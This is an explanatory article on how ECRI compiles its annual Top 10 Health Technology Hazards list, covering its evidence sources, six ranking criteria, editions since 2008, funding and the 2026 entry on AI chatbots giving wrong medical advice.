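# ECRI's Top 10 Health Technology Hazards list: how it is made and how it has changed

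## What the list is and what can appear on it

The Top 10 Health Technology Hazards is an annual ranked list of dangers from medical devices and other health care technology. ECRI, a Pennsylvania nonprofit that tests medical devices and studies patient safety, publishes it for hospitals, surgery centers, senior care facilities and manufacturers. In the 2026 edition, the misuse of AI chatbots ranks first and impure water used in sterilizing instruments ranks last. Other entries include insulin pump recalls that fail to reach patients and old devices that give hackers access to a hospital's network.

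### ECRI and its work

ECRI began in 1968 as the Emergency Care Research Institute. ECRI's *About Us* traces the idea to 1963, when a defibrillator failed and a four-year-old boy died during the hospital internship of ECRI's founder, the physician Joel Nobel. In 1971 ECRI published the first issue of its journal *Health Devices*, and it has collected and analyzed reports of device problems ever since, according to ECRI's *Top 10 Health Tech Hazards for 2023*. The journal compared devices by brand and also published the hazards list. The 2011 list first appeared in the November 2010 issue, according to a press release (ECRI, 2010).

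Device testing remains central to ECRI's work. According to ECRI's *Independent Device Evaluation*, clinicians, manufacturers and ECRI's own experts develop a test method for a type of device, ECRI's engineers apply it to every competing product, and members of certain ECRI programs can see the results as ratings out of five stars. ECRI estimates in *Advantages of Working with the Device Evaluation Program* that about half of US and Canadian hospitals use these ratings when they choose equipment.

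Hospitals also hire ECRI to investigate accidents. Since 2008 it has run a patient safety organization (PSO), a federally listed body that receives legally confidential safety reports from care providers. In 2020 it took over the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which works on medication errors. Until April 2026 ECRI also sold spending and recall management services. It then moved both into a new company, Staritas, with money from the investment firm Accel-KKR, and said it would now concentrate on patient safety and assessing technology. The partners did not disclose the terms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI spins out healthcare supply chain division into Staritas*.

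Much of the newer work concerns AI. ECRI (2026) announced in August that its Problem Reporting Network, where device users report failures, would also collect errors involving AI. In November it said it would work with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

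### What the list is for

ECRI uses the list to tell the health care industry which risks to work on next. The free brief for the latest edition, *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), says ECRI's experts believe the ten hazards "warrant the greatest attention for the coming year". ECRI considers how often hospitals report problems and how much harm the problems do, then judges which should take priority, so the ten need not be the most frequently reported or the most harmful.

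A high rank is therefore weak evidence about the amount of harm. In the 2026 edition, ECRI ranks chatbots first and tubing misconnections fifth. But in the brief, it reports deaths from misconnections that sent liquid food meant for the stomach into a vein, and none from chatbots.

CBS News' *Health Technology*, a report on the second edition, wrongly described the ten hazards as "ordered by decreasing severity". ECRI's descriptions at the time may have encouraged that reading. In its release on the 2011 edition, ECRI said it updated the list according to the prevalence and severity of the incidents that hospitals reported, along with its databases and the judgment of its staff. ECRI's present wording makes judgment the main factor.

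ECRI warns that most of the hazards it has dropped from the list persist, so a hazard's absence means little. It also warns that some of the ten will not apply to a given hospital, and asks readers to judge the hazards in their own buildings by the same factors it uses.

ECRI also publishes a separate Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns list with ISMP. That list covers care as a whole, and for 2026 it included staff shortages and the loss of rural health services, according to Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns*. The two lists can overlap on topics that involve both technology and clinical practice, and for 2016 they shared three topics, according to ECRI's *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns for Healthcare Organizations* (2016).

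### Hazards and generic hazards

ECRI defines a hazard as a fault in a device or system, a feature of its design, or a way of using it that could put patients or users at risk in some circumstances. A device can qualify even if it works exactly as its maker intended and has harmed nobody. The definition covers risks to staff as well as patients. The second edition included needlestick injuries, and for 2026 ECRI counts workers' injuries from repeating laborious cleaning procedures among the consequences of poor cleaning instructions.

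Some entries fit even this wording only loosely. Number six for 2026 is hospitals' failure to put safety technology, such as barcode checks on drugs, into use around surgery, so the danger comes from the absence of a device.

ECRI also limits the list to what it calls generic hazards, problems that come with a type of medical technology or a combination of types. It leaves out problems specific to one model or supplier.

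A fault limited to one maker's products cannot be an entry on the list, however serious it is. In October 2024, for example, ECRI used an alert, which is a notice about a particular product, to report a fault in Medtronic's MiniMed 600 and 700 series insulin pumps. Their battery life could fall if someone dropped or bumped them.

Errors in programming infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into the body at a set rate, can appear on the list. Staff can enter a wrong dose on a pump of any make, and if the controls of many makes confuse them, the problem is with the type of device. ECRI did list these errors, and CBS News named them among five hazards that had dropped off the list by the second edition.

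Faults in single models can also add up to a generic hazard, so the line is less sharp than these two cases suggest. Number four for 2026 is the failure of recall notices to reach people who manage diabetes at home. The entry draws on two dozen ECRI alerts from 2023 to 2025, each about a named product, such as one company's glucose sensor or another's insulin pump. It describes four of these recalls without naming the makers, which appear only in the list of resources at the back. The topic was eligible because in every case the warning might not reach the patient, or might not make sense to a patient who got it.

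For a hospital the rule has a plain consequence. The list can prompt it to check how its nurses program pumps, but it will not learn from the list which pump to withdraw or which to buy. For that it needs alerts, recall notices and comparative tests. (ECRI's announcement of the 2026 spin-off, which moved recall management to Staritas, did not specify which of the two organizations would issue the alerts from then on.)

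The top entry for 2026 concerns general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, which are not medical devices. Their makers did not design them for health care and regulators do not oversee them for that purpose, yet patients, clinicians and hospital technology managers ask them health questions. The answers sound authoritative but are sometimes dangerously wrong. ECRI's warning also covers less obviously medical questions, such as what supplies to buy or how to operate a device, because in its tests some chatbots recommended products or methods that could hurt patients or staff.

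ECRI can name five products without breaking the rule against singling out suppliers because it attributes the problem to the whole type of product. The entry fits less well with the rule's reference to "medical technologies". In practice, a technology seems to qualify once people use it in ways that can affect care.

### How to number the editions

Each edition is named after the year it is meant for, which is often not the year it came out. ECRI released the 2018 edition in November 2017 and the 2019 edition in September 2018. More recently, it has released editions in January of the year in the title, as it did for 2022 and 2023.

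ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026 Executive Brief*, the web page for the latest edition, says the list was created in 2008. But on December 23, 2008, HealthLeaders Media's *Top hazards from medical devices in hospitals* (2008) called the list it was covering ECRI's "second-annual" report, and CBS News counted the same way. By that count, the first list came out in late 2007 as the edition for 2008, and ECRI's date is right if it refers to the year in the title.

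ECRI's later numbering is consistent with a first list for 2008. ECRI called the 2011 edition its fourth, and its 2026 brief describes the report as "now in its 19th year". Anyone who thinks the first list was published in 2008 will assign it to 2009 and wrongly count the 2026 edition as the 18th. Subtracting 2008 from 2026 leads to the same error.

### What readers get free

Anyone can download the executive brief. The 2026 brief is 20 pages long and includes the full ranking, an explanation of how ECRI chose the topics, about a page on each hazard, and a list of further resources. Members of ECRI's programs also get the full report, which comes with a Solutions Kit that describes each hazard at greater length and gives step-by-step recommendations for dealing with it.

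The brief does contain advice, but the amount varies by entry. ECRI advises all readers to strengthen recovery plans, keep reliable backups and hold drills in case a hospital suddenly loses its electronic systems. It gives general encouragement on substandard and counterfeit products, such as using purchasing power to demand quality, and mentions that it has recommendations to support this effort. Many of the resources at the back are for members only.

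In December 2010, ECRI offered the complete list for 2011, including its recommendations, free to any health care professional who registered. By the 2023 edition, non-members could download only an overview. A hospital without a membership can still use the list to decide what to look into, but it will have to find much of the detailed guidance elsewhere.

### Income and independence

The list has free and paid versions, which raises the question of whether it is partly an advertisement. CBS News asked this about the second edition, when ECRI put only the top five hazards in its press release and asked for an email address in exchange for the full report. CBS called the list "a huge service", but suspected that ECRI was collecting addresses to sell journal subscriptions or access to more detailed reports.

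ECRI's tax filings make the suspicion reasonable. For 2024 it reported revenue of $80.4 million, of which $78.0 million, or 97 percent, came from its programs and services and none from donations, according to ProPublica's *Emergency Care Research Institute*. In the 2020 filing, which ProPublica also reproduces, memberships and publications brought in $51.1 million and technical assistance $16.0 million, out of a total of $69.8 million. ECRI described the hazards list in that filing as part of its membership and publications work, and disclosed that the pay of two sales employees depended partly on revenue. These figures predate the 2026 spin-off, so the proportions may have changed, but ECRI has plainly depended on selling services, and a widely read free list helps it find customers.

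ECRI does, however, have rules on conflicts of interest, which it says it has enforced since 1971. According to ECRI's *Conflict of Interest*, it accepts no grants, gifts, finder's fees or consulting projects from medical device or drug companies, and no advertising from anyone. Employees may not own shares in such companies, and ECRI checks their federal tax returns for this. Companies may not use ECRI's name or studies to promote their products. The 2024 tax filing, reproduced in Siviq's *Emergency Care Research Institute*, adds that every employee must certify each year that they have disclosed any conflict, and that a committee reviews the answers.

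These strict rules make it hard for a manufacturer to pay to keep a hazard off the list, but they allow some contact with industry. ECRI asks manufacturers to lend it equipment for testing free of charge, and participating manufacturers review the results before publication. Its president since 2018, Marcus Schabacker, was previously chief scientific officer at Baxter, a medical products company. ECRI does not name subscriptions among the payments it forbids, and its *Manufacturers* encourages device companies to review ECRI's research and market data. ECRI's filing for 2022 lists a senior account executive for manufacturers. None of this shows that a company has influenced the list, and the filings do not separate what manufacturers pay from what hospitals pay.

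The rules are much less relevant to the worry that CBS raised. They guard against the influence of device makers' money, but the incentive to attract members comes from ECRI's own business. That incentive could favor topics that draw press coverage, and likely publicity is one of the six factors that ECRI weighs. But it also gives ECRI a reason to avoid trivial hazards, which would give hospitals that pay for guidance a reason to leave. Readers can reasonably trust that manufacturers don't pay for placement on the list and still allow for ECRI's interest in having it noticed.

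## Gathering the evidence: incident reports, investigations and laboratory tests

Topics on the list often start with a report from someone who used a device and saw it fail. According to ECRI's 2026 brief, its staff add what they learn from investigating accidents, testing devices, visiting hospitals, reading the literature and talking to people who use, buy and sell equipment. *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard* (Blum, 2026) also mentions surveys of ECRI's members. Most of these sources are good at showing that a problem exists but give little indication of how common it is.

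### The Problem Reporting Network

ECRI has run the Problem Reporting Network since 1972. It is free and confidential, and the reports come from people close to the event, such as nurses and the clinical engineers who maintain a hospital's equipment. They can report near misses as well as injuries.

Incident reports matter because no manufacturer can anticipate everything that will happen to a product in daily use. A single report can reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. But it describes one event as one person saw it, and that person may be wrong about the cause. ECRI also hears only about problems that somebody noticed and reported.

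ECRI does not say how many reports it now receives each year. In the 2026 brief, it mentions only "thousands" of technology-related reports from the network and the PSO combined, and does not state the period they cover.

### Confidential reports to the PSO

Hospitals and other care providers that take part in ECRI's PSO send it data on many kinds of safety events. In August 2026 ECRI said the PSO had collected more than 8 million reports, which cover patient safety as a whole, not just device problems.

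Because reports to the PSO are legally confidential, a hospital can describe its own mistakes with less fear that the account will be used in a lawsuit. The PSO may therefore learn of failures of training or communication that a report about a piece of equipment would leave out. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the reports behind an entry on the list. The data come only from providers that chose to participate, and a report about a patient's fall or a drug error may not identify the device involved.

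### What happens to one report

Suppose a nurse finds that an infusion pump sometimes stops without sounding its alarm, and the hospital reports this to the Problem Reporting Network. ECRI's public descriptions suggest the following sequence:

1. The hospital describes the problem in its own words on an online form, such as the one in ECRI's *Report a Device Problem*.
2. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts triage the report and investigate it, as ECRI says they do with every submission. ECRI does not document how they set priorities, or when they examine the device itself instead of relying on the hospital's account.
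3. If they believe the pump is hazardous, ECRI notifies the manufacturer and encourages it to correct the fault, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. It also tells the hospital what it has learned.
4. ECRI adds the report to its databases and may publish an alert or a hazard report with advice on reducing the risk. It gives each of these an action priority to guide hospitals' response, as Loma Linda University Health explains to its own staff. ECRI does not document how much evidence it needs before it publishes.
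5. A member of ECRI's staff may nominate the topic for the annual list. ECRI does not document any threshold for this step, such as a minimum number of reports.

For the fifth step, the problem must also be broader than the one the nurse reported. If ECRI's databases contain similar reports about pumps from several makers, the staff may have found a generic hazard.

### Why report counts are not rates

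Because reporting is voluntary, ECRI may not learn of every failure. It also usually doesn't know how many times hospitals have used a device, so it can't calculate a failure rate.

A simple count of reports can mislead because it ignores how often each device is used. In a hypothetical case, ECRI receives 40 reports about pump A, which hospitals used 200,000 times, and 15 about pump B, which they used 30,000 times. Pump A has more reports, but its rate is 20 per 100,000 uses, compared with 50 per 100,000 for pump B.

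Even this comparison assumes that staff report the same share of failures for both pumps. If they report every failure of pump B but only one in five failures of pump A, then pump A actually failed 200 times, or 100 times per 100,000 uses, which makes it the worse pump.

Trends over time have the same weakness. A rise in reports may mean that a device is failing more often, that more hospitals are using it, or that staff have become more willing to report. A public warning from ECRI could itself make staff more willing to report.

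### Underreporting as a hazard

ECRI ranked the shortage of reports tenth in its 2023 list, under the title "Underreporting Device-Related Issues May Risk Recurrence". In an article for TechNation, a trade magazine for people who maintain medical equipment, ECRI wrote that staff don't report problems because they lack time, don't know how, fear punishment, assume a colleague will do it, or believe nothing will come of it. Many also see no need for a report if nobody was hurt.

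Another problem, according to the article, is that staff may blame themselves for an error that a device's design encourages many people to make. If ten nurses misread the same confusing display and each blames their own carelessness, ECRI may never hear about the display. Voluntary reports therefore probably understate design problems relative to obvious breakdowns, even though design problems can affect a whole type of device.

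ECRI advised hospitals to use a short form with few required fields, to avoid making staff report the same problem more than once, and to tell staff what happened as a result of their reports. ECRI did not estimate in the article how many problems go unreported.

### Investigations, tests and hospital visits

An accident investigation can reveal much more than an incident report because investigators can examine the device, read the records and question the people who were there. ECRI says its teams also consider the staff, their tasks, the organization and the physical surroundings, so they can establish, for example, that a poor room layout contributed to an injury. However, each investigation explains only one event. Hospitals are also more likely to ask for an investigation after serious harm than after a near miss, so investigations are a poor guide to minor or gradual problems.

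ECRI's engineers also test devices in a laboratory, where they can repeat a test, change one condition at a time, and find a fault before it hurts anyone. They can also find faults that users have grown used to. When ECRI asked a clinician about a problem its engineers had found in testing, the clinician replied that "we see that problem all the time, but we figured out a workaround", according to TechNation. Staff who work around a fault may not report it, so reports alone aren't enough. But a laboratory can't fully reproduce a tired nurse on a noisy ward or years of wear, and engineers find only what their tests can detect.

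Hospital visits fill some of that gap, because ECRI's staff can watch people work. A clinical engineer quoted in the same article often found equipment on the hospital floor that was "broken, yet being used anyway". A visitor might notice such equipment even if nobody had reported it. But visits cover only a few places for a short time, and people may be more careful when someone is watching.

Published literature comes from researchers, regulators and standards bodies. A well-designed study can count both failures and uses, so it can provide the failure rates that incident reports lack. But studies take time, and researchers may never study a mundane problem with a widely used device.

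ECRI's staff talk to clinicians, engineers, technology managers, purchasing staff, administrators and suppliers, and these conversations can reveal problems much sooner. Purchasing staff may know about a shortage of reliable products before any patient is hurt, and suppliers know their own devices well. But these accounts are anecdotes, and suppliers have a commercial reason to blame users for problems with their devices.

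ECRI does not always make clear which source supports a claim. For instance, *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* says ECRI knows of cases in which water problems forced hospitals to cut back sharply on surgery. It doesn't give the number of cases or say whether ECRI learned of them from reports, visits or conversations. Readers therefore can't judge how widespread the problem is, even if they accept that it happens.

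### The chatbot tests behind the 2026 edition

For the top entry on its 2026 list, ECRI tested chatbots itself. It deliberately chose commonly available ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, an account of an ECRI webinar by the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency. ECRI left out chatbots designed for health care, such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that draws on medical journals.

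ECRI made this choice because its warning was about general-purpose chatbots. These chatbots have no particular medical safeguards, as ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told Southwick (2026) in an interview for *Chatbots rank as most dangerous healthcare hazard*. The tests are therefore not evidence for or against the specialized products.

In one question described in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, ECRI asked whether it would be acceptable to place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade. In electrosurgery, a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current, and the return electrode is a pad on the skin that carries the current safely out of the body. Over a bony area, the pad may make poor contact and concentrate the current in a small patch of skin. One chatbot wrongly answered that the placement was appropriate,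 and following this advice would have put the patient at risk of burns.

The example falls within ECRI's expertise. ECRI had listed misconceptions about electrosurgery among its ten hazards for 2023, so its staff could easily recognize an error that might look plausible to someone else. The question also came from hospital work, which makes it a useful complement to tests of whether chatbots can diagnose an illness.

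ECRI's experts said chatbots had also suggested incorrect diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests, promoted poor medical supplies and invented body parts. ECRI did not say whether all these answers came from its own tests. In the brief, it attributes to testing only the harmful advice about products and how to use them.

ECRI did not name the chatbot that gave the electrode advice. It also did not publish, in the free brief or the press release, how many questions it asked, which versions of the chatbots it used, whether it repeated the questions, or what proportion of the answers were wrong. One dangerous answer is enough to establish a hazard under ECRI's definition, but not to rank the chatbots or to tell whether they are more dangerous than a web search or a hurried colleague.

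For most devices, ECRI has some reports of failures but little idea of how often the devices are used. For chatbots, there is a rough figure for use. ECRI's release cites an OpenAI analysis in which more than 40 million people a day turned to ChatGPT for health information. Nobody knows how many of them got a dangerous answer. If one in 100,000 did, an invented figure, that would still be 400 people a day, so ECRI's concern is reasonable even if such answers are rare.

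Outside researchers have published more about their methods. For a study in the journal BMJ Open, researchers asked five popular chatbots ten questions in each of five categories, including cancer, vaccines and nutrition, in February 2025. They rated half of the answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026). But they wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains. The failure rate for ordinary questions could therefore be much lower.

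A newer study is closer to ECRI's warning about supplies. In October, Thompson (2026) reported in *Don't Trust AI For Blood Pressure Monitor Recommendations, Study Warns* that three of four leading AI tools often recommended blood pressure monitors that had not been validated for accuracy.

Chatbots also change faster than most medical equipment. ECRI released its findings in January 2026, so its tests predate the models of late 2026, which may handle the electrode question correctly and make different mistakes. At the January webcast, Schabacker said that chatbots are designed to sound definitive and not to say "I'm not sure". That was too sweeping, because some do admit uncertainty, though users can't count on it. The advice to check important answers with a qualified person still applies even when particular examples are out of date.

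### New ways to collect evidence on AI

Healthcare Dive noted that AI had ranked among the top five hazards since the 2024 edition, but the Problem Reporting Network had no explicit pathway for AI errors until August 2026. When ECRI announced the new pathway, it said that health care had no central system for tracking how often AI tools give incorrect or misleading outputs, or how often those outputs reach a patient.

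ECRI's survey suggests that many hospitals could not supply those figures. Of 124 respondents, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31 percent had in the past year encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are percentages of respondents, not of AI outputs, so they don't provide an error rate either.

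The extended network addresses the lack of detailed cases. Hospitals and clinicians can now report suspected errors by any AI tool they use at work, including errors they caught in time. By November ECRI had begun to receive such reports, Schabacker said at a Las Vegas conference covered by Health Data Management. If several hospitals report the same kind of failure in different products, ECRI will have better grounds for a future entry than a few bad answers in its own tests.

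But people can't report an error they don't notice, and AI errors can be hard to notice. Schabacker gave the example of a clinician who checks an AI tool's reading of an X-ray. A brief glance satisfies a rule that a human must review the image, but the hospital still doesn't know how often reviewers catch serious mistakes. ECRI also directed its call for reports at health care providers and clinicians, so it may hear little about bad advice that patients get from chatbots at home.

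The second project is to develop a way of evaluating AI-enabled devices in real use. Schabacker said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help with this, and that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part. The aim is to measure how devices perform over time where clinicians use them, because a device that works well in one population may do worse in another, for example if its accuracy varies with skin color. If the hospitals record every use as well as every error, they could calculate the failure rates that voluntary reports can't provide.

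This is still a plan, and Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals. The details of the contract come from his remarks. Because the contract concerns medical devices, it may not help measure errors by the general-purpose chatbots at the top of the 2026 list.

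## Choosing and ranking the ten: nominations, criteria and votes

ECRI's staff nominate topics, reviewers each pick their top choices, and ECRI decides the final ten and their order. ECRI has described the nominations in much the same way for years, but its descriptions of how it reaches the final list are less consistent.

### From nominations to a final list

Engineers, scientists, clinicians and patient safety analysts nominate topics, drawing on their own work and on the evidence described above. Rob Schluth, the ECRI project manager in charge of the list, told HealthLeaders that about 100 analysts took part for the 2016 edition. Professionals from ECRI's programs and affiliated organizations, along with outside advisors, then review the topics and choose their top ten.

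In a post on the 2023 edition, ECRI called this stage a vote. An internal committee then studied the voting data, debated the merits of each topic and selected the final ten, so the vote was advisory.

In the 2026 brief, ECRI doesn't mention a vote or a committee. It says only that it uses the reviewers' selections as "feedback" to produce the final report. ECRI may have shortened the description without changing the procedure, but readers can't confirm that. Advisory Board (2026) writes that the staff and outside advisors select the top ten themselves, which gives the advisors more power than ECRI describes.

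ECRI's customers have also had some say in the order. In December 2021, ECRI (2021) held a members-only webcast to present its topics for 2022 and asked viewers to choose the ones that affected them most. It told them their answers would "help us determine the final ranking". ECRI made the same offer for 2023. Members' views are useful because they know their own hospitals' problems, but those who attend a webcast may not be typical, and asking what affects them most favors familiar problems over rare or hidden ones. ECRI does not mention a poll in its description of the 2026 method.

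The way ECRI counts the reviewers' votes could also change the result. Suppose 100 reviewers each list ten topics. One topic appears on 60 lists, always in tenth place, and another appears on 45, always in first. If ECRI counts only how many lists each topic appears on, the tenth-place topic wins by 60 to 45. If a first place earns ten points and a tenth place earns one, the other topic wins by 450 to 60. ECRI has not explained which method it uses, or whether reviewers rank their ten. A committee that debates the topics could correct for either method's quirks.

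### The six criteria

ECRI weighs the topics by six criteria, and in the 2026 brief it explains each one with questions:

| Criterion | What ECRI asks |
|---|---|
| Severity | How likely is the hazard to cause serious injury or death? |
| Frequency | How likely is the hazard, and does it occur often? |
| Breadth | Are many facilities or care settings likely to experience it? If it occurs, could the consequences spread to many people? |
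| Insidiousness | Is the problem hard to recognize? Could it lead to a series of further errors before anyone finds or corrects it? |
| Public profile | Is the hazard likely to attract publicity, or have the media already reported it? Could an affected organization get negative attention? Have regulators or accrediting bodies focused on it? |
| Preventability | Can people take practical steps now to prevent the problem or reduce the risk? Would greater awareness help? |

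Frequency and breadth are easy to confuse. A sudden loss of all electronic systems may be rare at any one hospital (low frequency) but can disrupt every ward at once (great breadth). Severity and frequency also overlap, because ECRI's severity question covers both how likely serious harm is and how bad it would be.

Preventability is the only criterion that every hazard must meet, at least to some degree, so a deadly hazard that nobody could prevent would be ineligible. Any one of the other five criteria can be enough to justify a preventable hazard's place on the list, so in principle it could qualify through publicity alone.

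The requirement that a hazard be preventable is not very strict, since greater awareness can count as prevention. ECRI says an engineering solution that removes a hazard is always better than training that can only warn of it, but a hazard can make the list without one. The 2026 hazards vary widely in how they can be prevented. Hospitals can buy tubing connectors that don't fit the wrong line, and ECRI cites the availability of products that can eliminate misconnections as a reason to pay attention to them. For chatbots, it mostly advises users to check the answers carefully.

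These rules determine which topics can be on the list, but not their order. Many topics could meet at least one criterion, so ECRI still has to decide how much each criterion counts.

### How the stated method has changed

ECRI's early descriptions of how it selected hazards focused mostly on evidence. In the introduction to the 2010 edition, which it later posted online as *Top 10 Technology Hazards* (2017), ECRI said it chose and ranked the hazards based on the likelihood and severity of problems reported in the past year, along with recalls and published literature. It admitted that any such list is "arbitrary to a degree", because nobody can define relative risks precisely and a hazard's importance varies by hospital.

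The following year, in *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2011* (2010), ECRI used wording closer to today's, presenting the list as its judgment about priorities rather than a count of the most frequent or most severe problems.

When ECRI (2011) released the 2012 edition, it said each hazard had met at least one of four criteria: it had caused injury or death, had occurred frequently, could affect many people, or had a high profile. There also had to be clear steps that hospitals could take to reduce the risk. James Keller, then an ECRI vice president, worded the first criterion differently in an interview for CareCloud's *Top Health Technology Hazards*, saying that a hazard "can harm or kill someone". His version does not require anyone to have been hurt already, and it is closer to the present question about severity.

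For the 2013 edition, ECRI added difficulty of recognition to its criteria, according to Infection Control Today's *ECRI Institute Releases Top 10 Health Technology Hazards Report for 2013* (2012). By the 2014 edition, it had phrased the criteria as six questions and described a staff vote. AJMC's *Alarm Hazards Remain Top Safety Concern in Hospitals* reported the current rule on preventability for the 2015 edition. By 2023, ECRI's description of the vote included outside advisors.

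These dates show when ECRI described each part of the method, which it may have begun using earlier. In the 2011 edition, for example, ECRI had already argued that its top hazard deserved attention partly because it was hard to notice.

### Two different ways to reach first place

That hazard was dose errors in radiotherapy, the use of radiation to treat cancer. ECRI thought such errors were rare, though probably underreported. Its alerts database contained over 40 relevant reports from July 2009 to July 2010, covering software errors, software changes that manufacturers required, and errors in calculating doses. These reports described equipment problems and didn't count injured patients. A year later, HealthLeaders reported in its article on the 2012 edition that it still wasn't clear how many patients such errors affected.

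ECRI ranked radiation therapy errors first because of their consequences and how long they could go unnoticed. Too much radiation can destroy healthy tissue, and treatment that misses part of a tumor can let the cancer return. The damage rarely shows at once, so a patient may receive the wrong dose several times before a clinical review reveals the mistake. Treatment plans were also becoming more complex, which left less room for error.

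The errors also had a high public profile. The World Health Organization published an assessment of radiotherapy risks in 2008, and a Pennsylvania patient safety agency published data on errors in 2009. In early 2010 the New York Times ran a series on patients badly injured by radiation.

Surgical staplers, which ranked first for 2020, had a much longer record of reported harm. ECRI (2019) cited an FDA analysis of 109,997 stapler incidents since 2011, of which 412 were deaths, 11,181 were serious injuries and 98,404 were malfunctions. ECRI itself had investigated 75 stapler accidents over two decades, several fatal, and had published 42 safety alerts.

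ECRI called the hazard "misuse" because harm more often results from the way surgeons use a stapler than from a fault in it, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ECRI Institute's Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2020* (2019). A surgeon may choose the wrong staple size, clamp tissue that is too thick or too thin, or fire the stapler over a clip. Training can prevent many of these errors. But about nine in ten of the incidents the FDA counted were malfunctions, and the totals don't show how many of those began with a user's mistake. The totals are therefore weaker evidence about misuse than about the serious harm staplers cause, for which they are good evidence.

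In its *2020 Top 10 Health Technology Hazards Executive Brief*, ECRI also mentioned "significant media attention" to staplers over the previous year and the FDA's efforts to reclassify them.

The two totals come from different databases, cover different periods and count different things, so they can't be used to judge which hazard was worse, but they show that a hazard doesn't need many reports to rank first. Both hazards could kill patients, hospitals could take known precautions against them, and the press had recently covered them.

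### Why the weights matter

Severe, hard-to-notice but apparently rare hazards, like the radiotherapy errors, are difficult to compare with common, obvious ones. The scores below are invented. They run from 1 to 5 and leave out public profile and preventability to keep the example short.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severity | 5 | 3 |
| Frequency | 1 | 5 |
| Breadth | 2 | 5 |
| Insidiousness | 5 | 1 |
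| Total with equal weights | 13 | 14 |
| Total with severity counted twice | 18 | 17 |

Adding the four scores with equal weights puts B ahead, but counting severity twice puts A ahead. Multiplying the scores puts B ahead again, by 75 to 50. People can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about the ranking.

ECRI explains its method in the 2026 brief without giving scores, weights, vote totals or the names of outside advisors. It may not use scores. Readers can't tell whether the top hazard won easily or by a single vote, or whether giving frequency slightly more weight would change the order.

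### Can judgment be checked?

Because ECRI withholds these details, nobody outside ECRI can reproduce the ranking. Two careful readers of the same incident reports could produce different lists and could not show which was closer to ECRI's reasoning.

ECRI's Schluth told HealthLeaders that choosing the hazards is "a judgment process" and "not a mathematical process". Bill Marella, then a director at ECRI's PSO, similarly defended the separate list of patient safety concerns when ECRI published it in 2016. He said that most organizations already know which of their problems are frequent and severe, so ECRI looks for problems that are fairly new or have taken a new form.

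A formula based on past reports would tend to favor long-established devices and miss problems that are just emerging, which is a good reason not to use one. ECRI said when introducing its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2014* (2017) that it had included some hazards because it expected them to become more common. It kept alarms and infusion pump errors in the top two places because they were already prevalent and could do serious harm.

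ECRI could publish the vote totals and say where the committee departed from them, while still presenting the ranking as a judgment. Until it does, small differences in rank mean little to an outsider, and a hospital has no good reason to address the fourth hazard before the fifth just because of the order.

### Does news coverage count for too much?

Public profile has the least to do with danger of all ECRI's criteria. An accident in a famous hospital may receive more coverage than a hundred similar accidents elsewhere, and that coverage can help the hazard get onto the list.

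In the 2016 edition, ECRI moved inadequately cleaned endoscopes, the flexible tubes that doctors use to look inside the body, into first place. 24x7 (2015), a trade magazine, reported that the change reflected a series of fatal infections with drug-resistant bacteria at major medical centers in 2014 and 2015. Schluth said ECRI's own investigations had found poor procedures that could affect many patients, and that these findings, "coupled with the press" about the infections, helped move the topic to the top. Because the deaths and the publicity came at the same time, it's impossible to say how far endoscopes would have risen without the publicity.

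ECRI considers publicity, including official attention, because it affects what hospital managers have to deal with. In introducing its *Top 10 Technology Hazards for 2012* (2017), ECRI noted that managers have to respond when a hazard makes national headlines or a new rule comes into force. When alarm hazards fell to second place for 2016, for example, hospitals were facing a January deadline to meet an alarm management goal set by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. Managers would reasonably want to hear about that deadline even if alarms had become no more dangerous.

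Hazards with little appeal to journalists can also make the list. Loose nuts and bolts on medical equipment came tenth for 2020, and poor water quality came tenth for 2026.

A hazard's public profile may count for more than ECRI intends. News coverage can make staff more willing to report a problem, so the same coverage could raise both a hazard's profile and its apparent frequency. This may not matter to someone who uses the list to prepare for questions from regulators and reporters, but it is a weakness for someone who wants to know what is most likely to hurt patients.

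### Using the criteria in one hospital

Since the 2012 edition, ECRI has advised hospitals to apply its criteria themselves. Two editions earlier, it warned that its ten hazards might not be a particular hospital's top ten.

With the 2012 edition, ECRI also introduced a web-based self-assessment tool for members of its Health Devices System, a subscription program. According to Infection Control Today, the 2013 version rated the risk from each of the ten hazards as low, medium or high, for a whole facility or a single department, and recommended ways to reduce it. Ratings by department are useful because an average for the whole hospital could hide a serious problem in one area, such as the operating rooms. ECRI still offered the tool with the 2014 edition (ECRI, 2013).

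A hospital can do much the same without the tool. It can start by removing hazards that don't apply and moving down those it has already reduced, such as tubing misconnections if it has switched to the safer connectors. Its incident reports give some idea of how often the remaining hazards occur, though staff won't have reported everything. To judge insidiousness, it can ask, for example, whether anyone would notice if a chatbot's advice had influenced a purchase.

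Preventability also varies between hospitals. ECRI acknowledges that few organizations can afford to replace all their old, insecure devices. A hospital that can't may still be able to isolate them on its network, which makes the hazard partly preventable at a lower cost.

In its 2023 post, ECRI recommends involving department leaders who can find the resources, frontline workers who can judge whether a solution is practical, purchasing staff who can look for safer products or negotiate with suppliers, and technical staff who can make the changes last.

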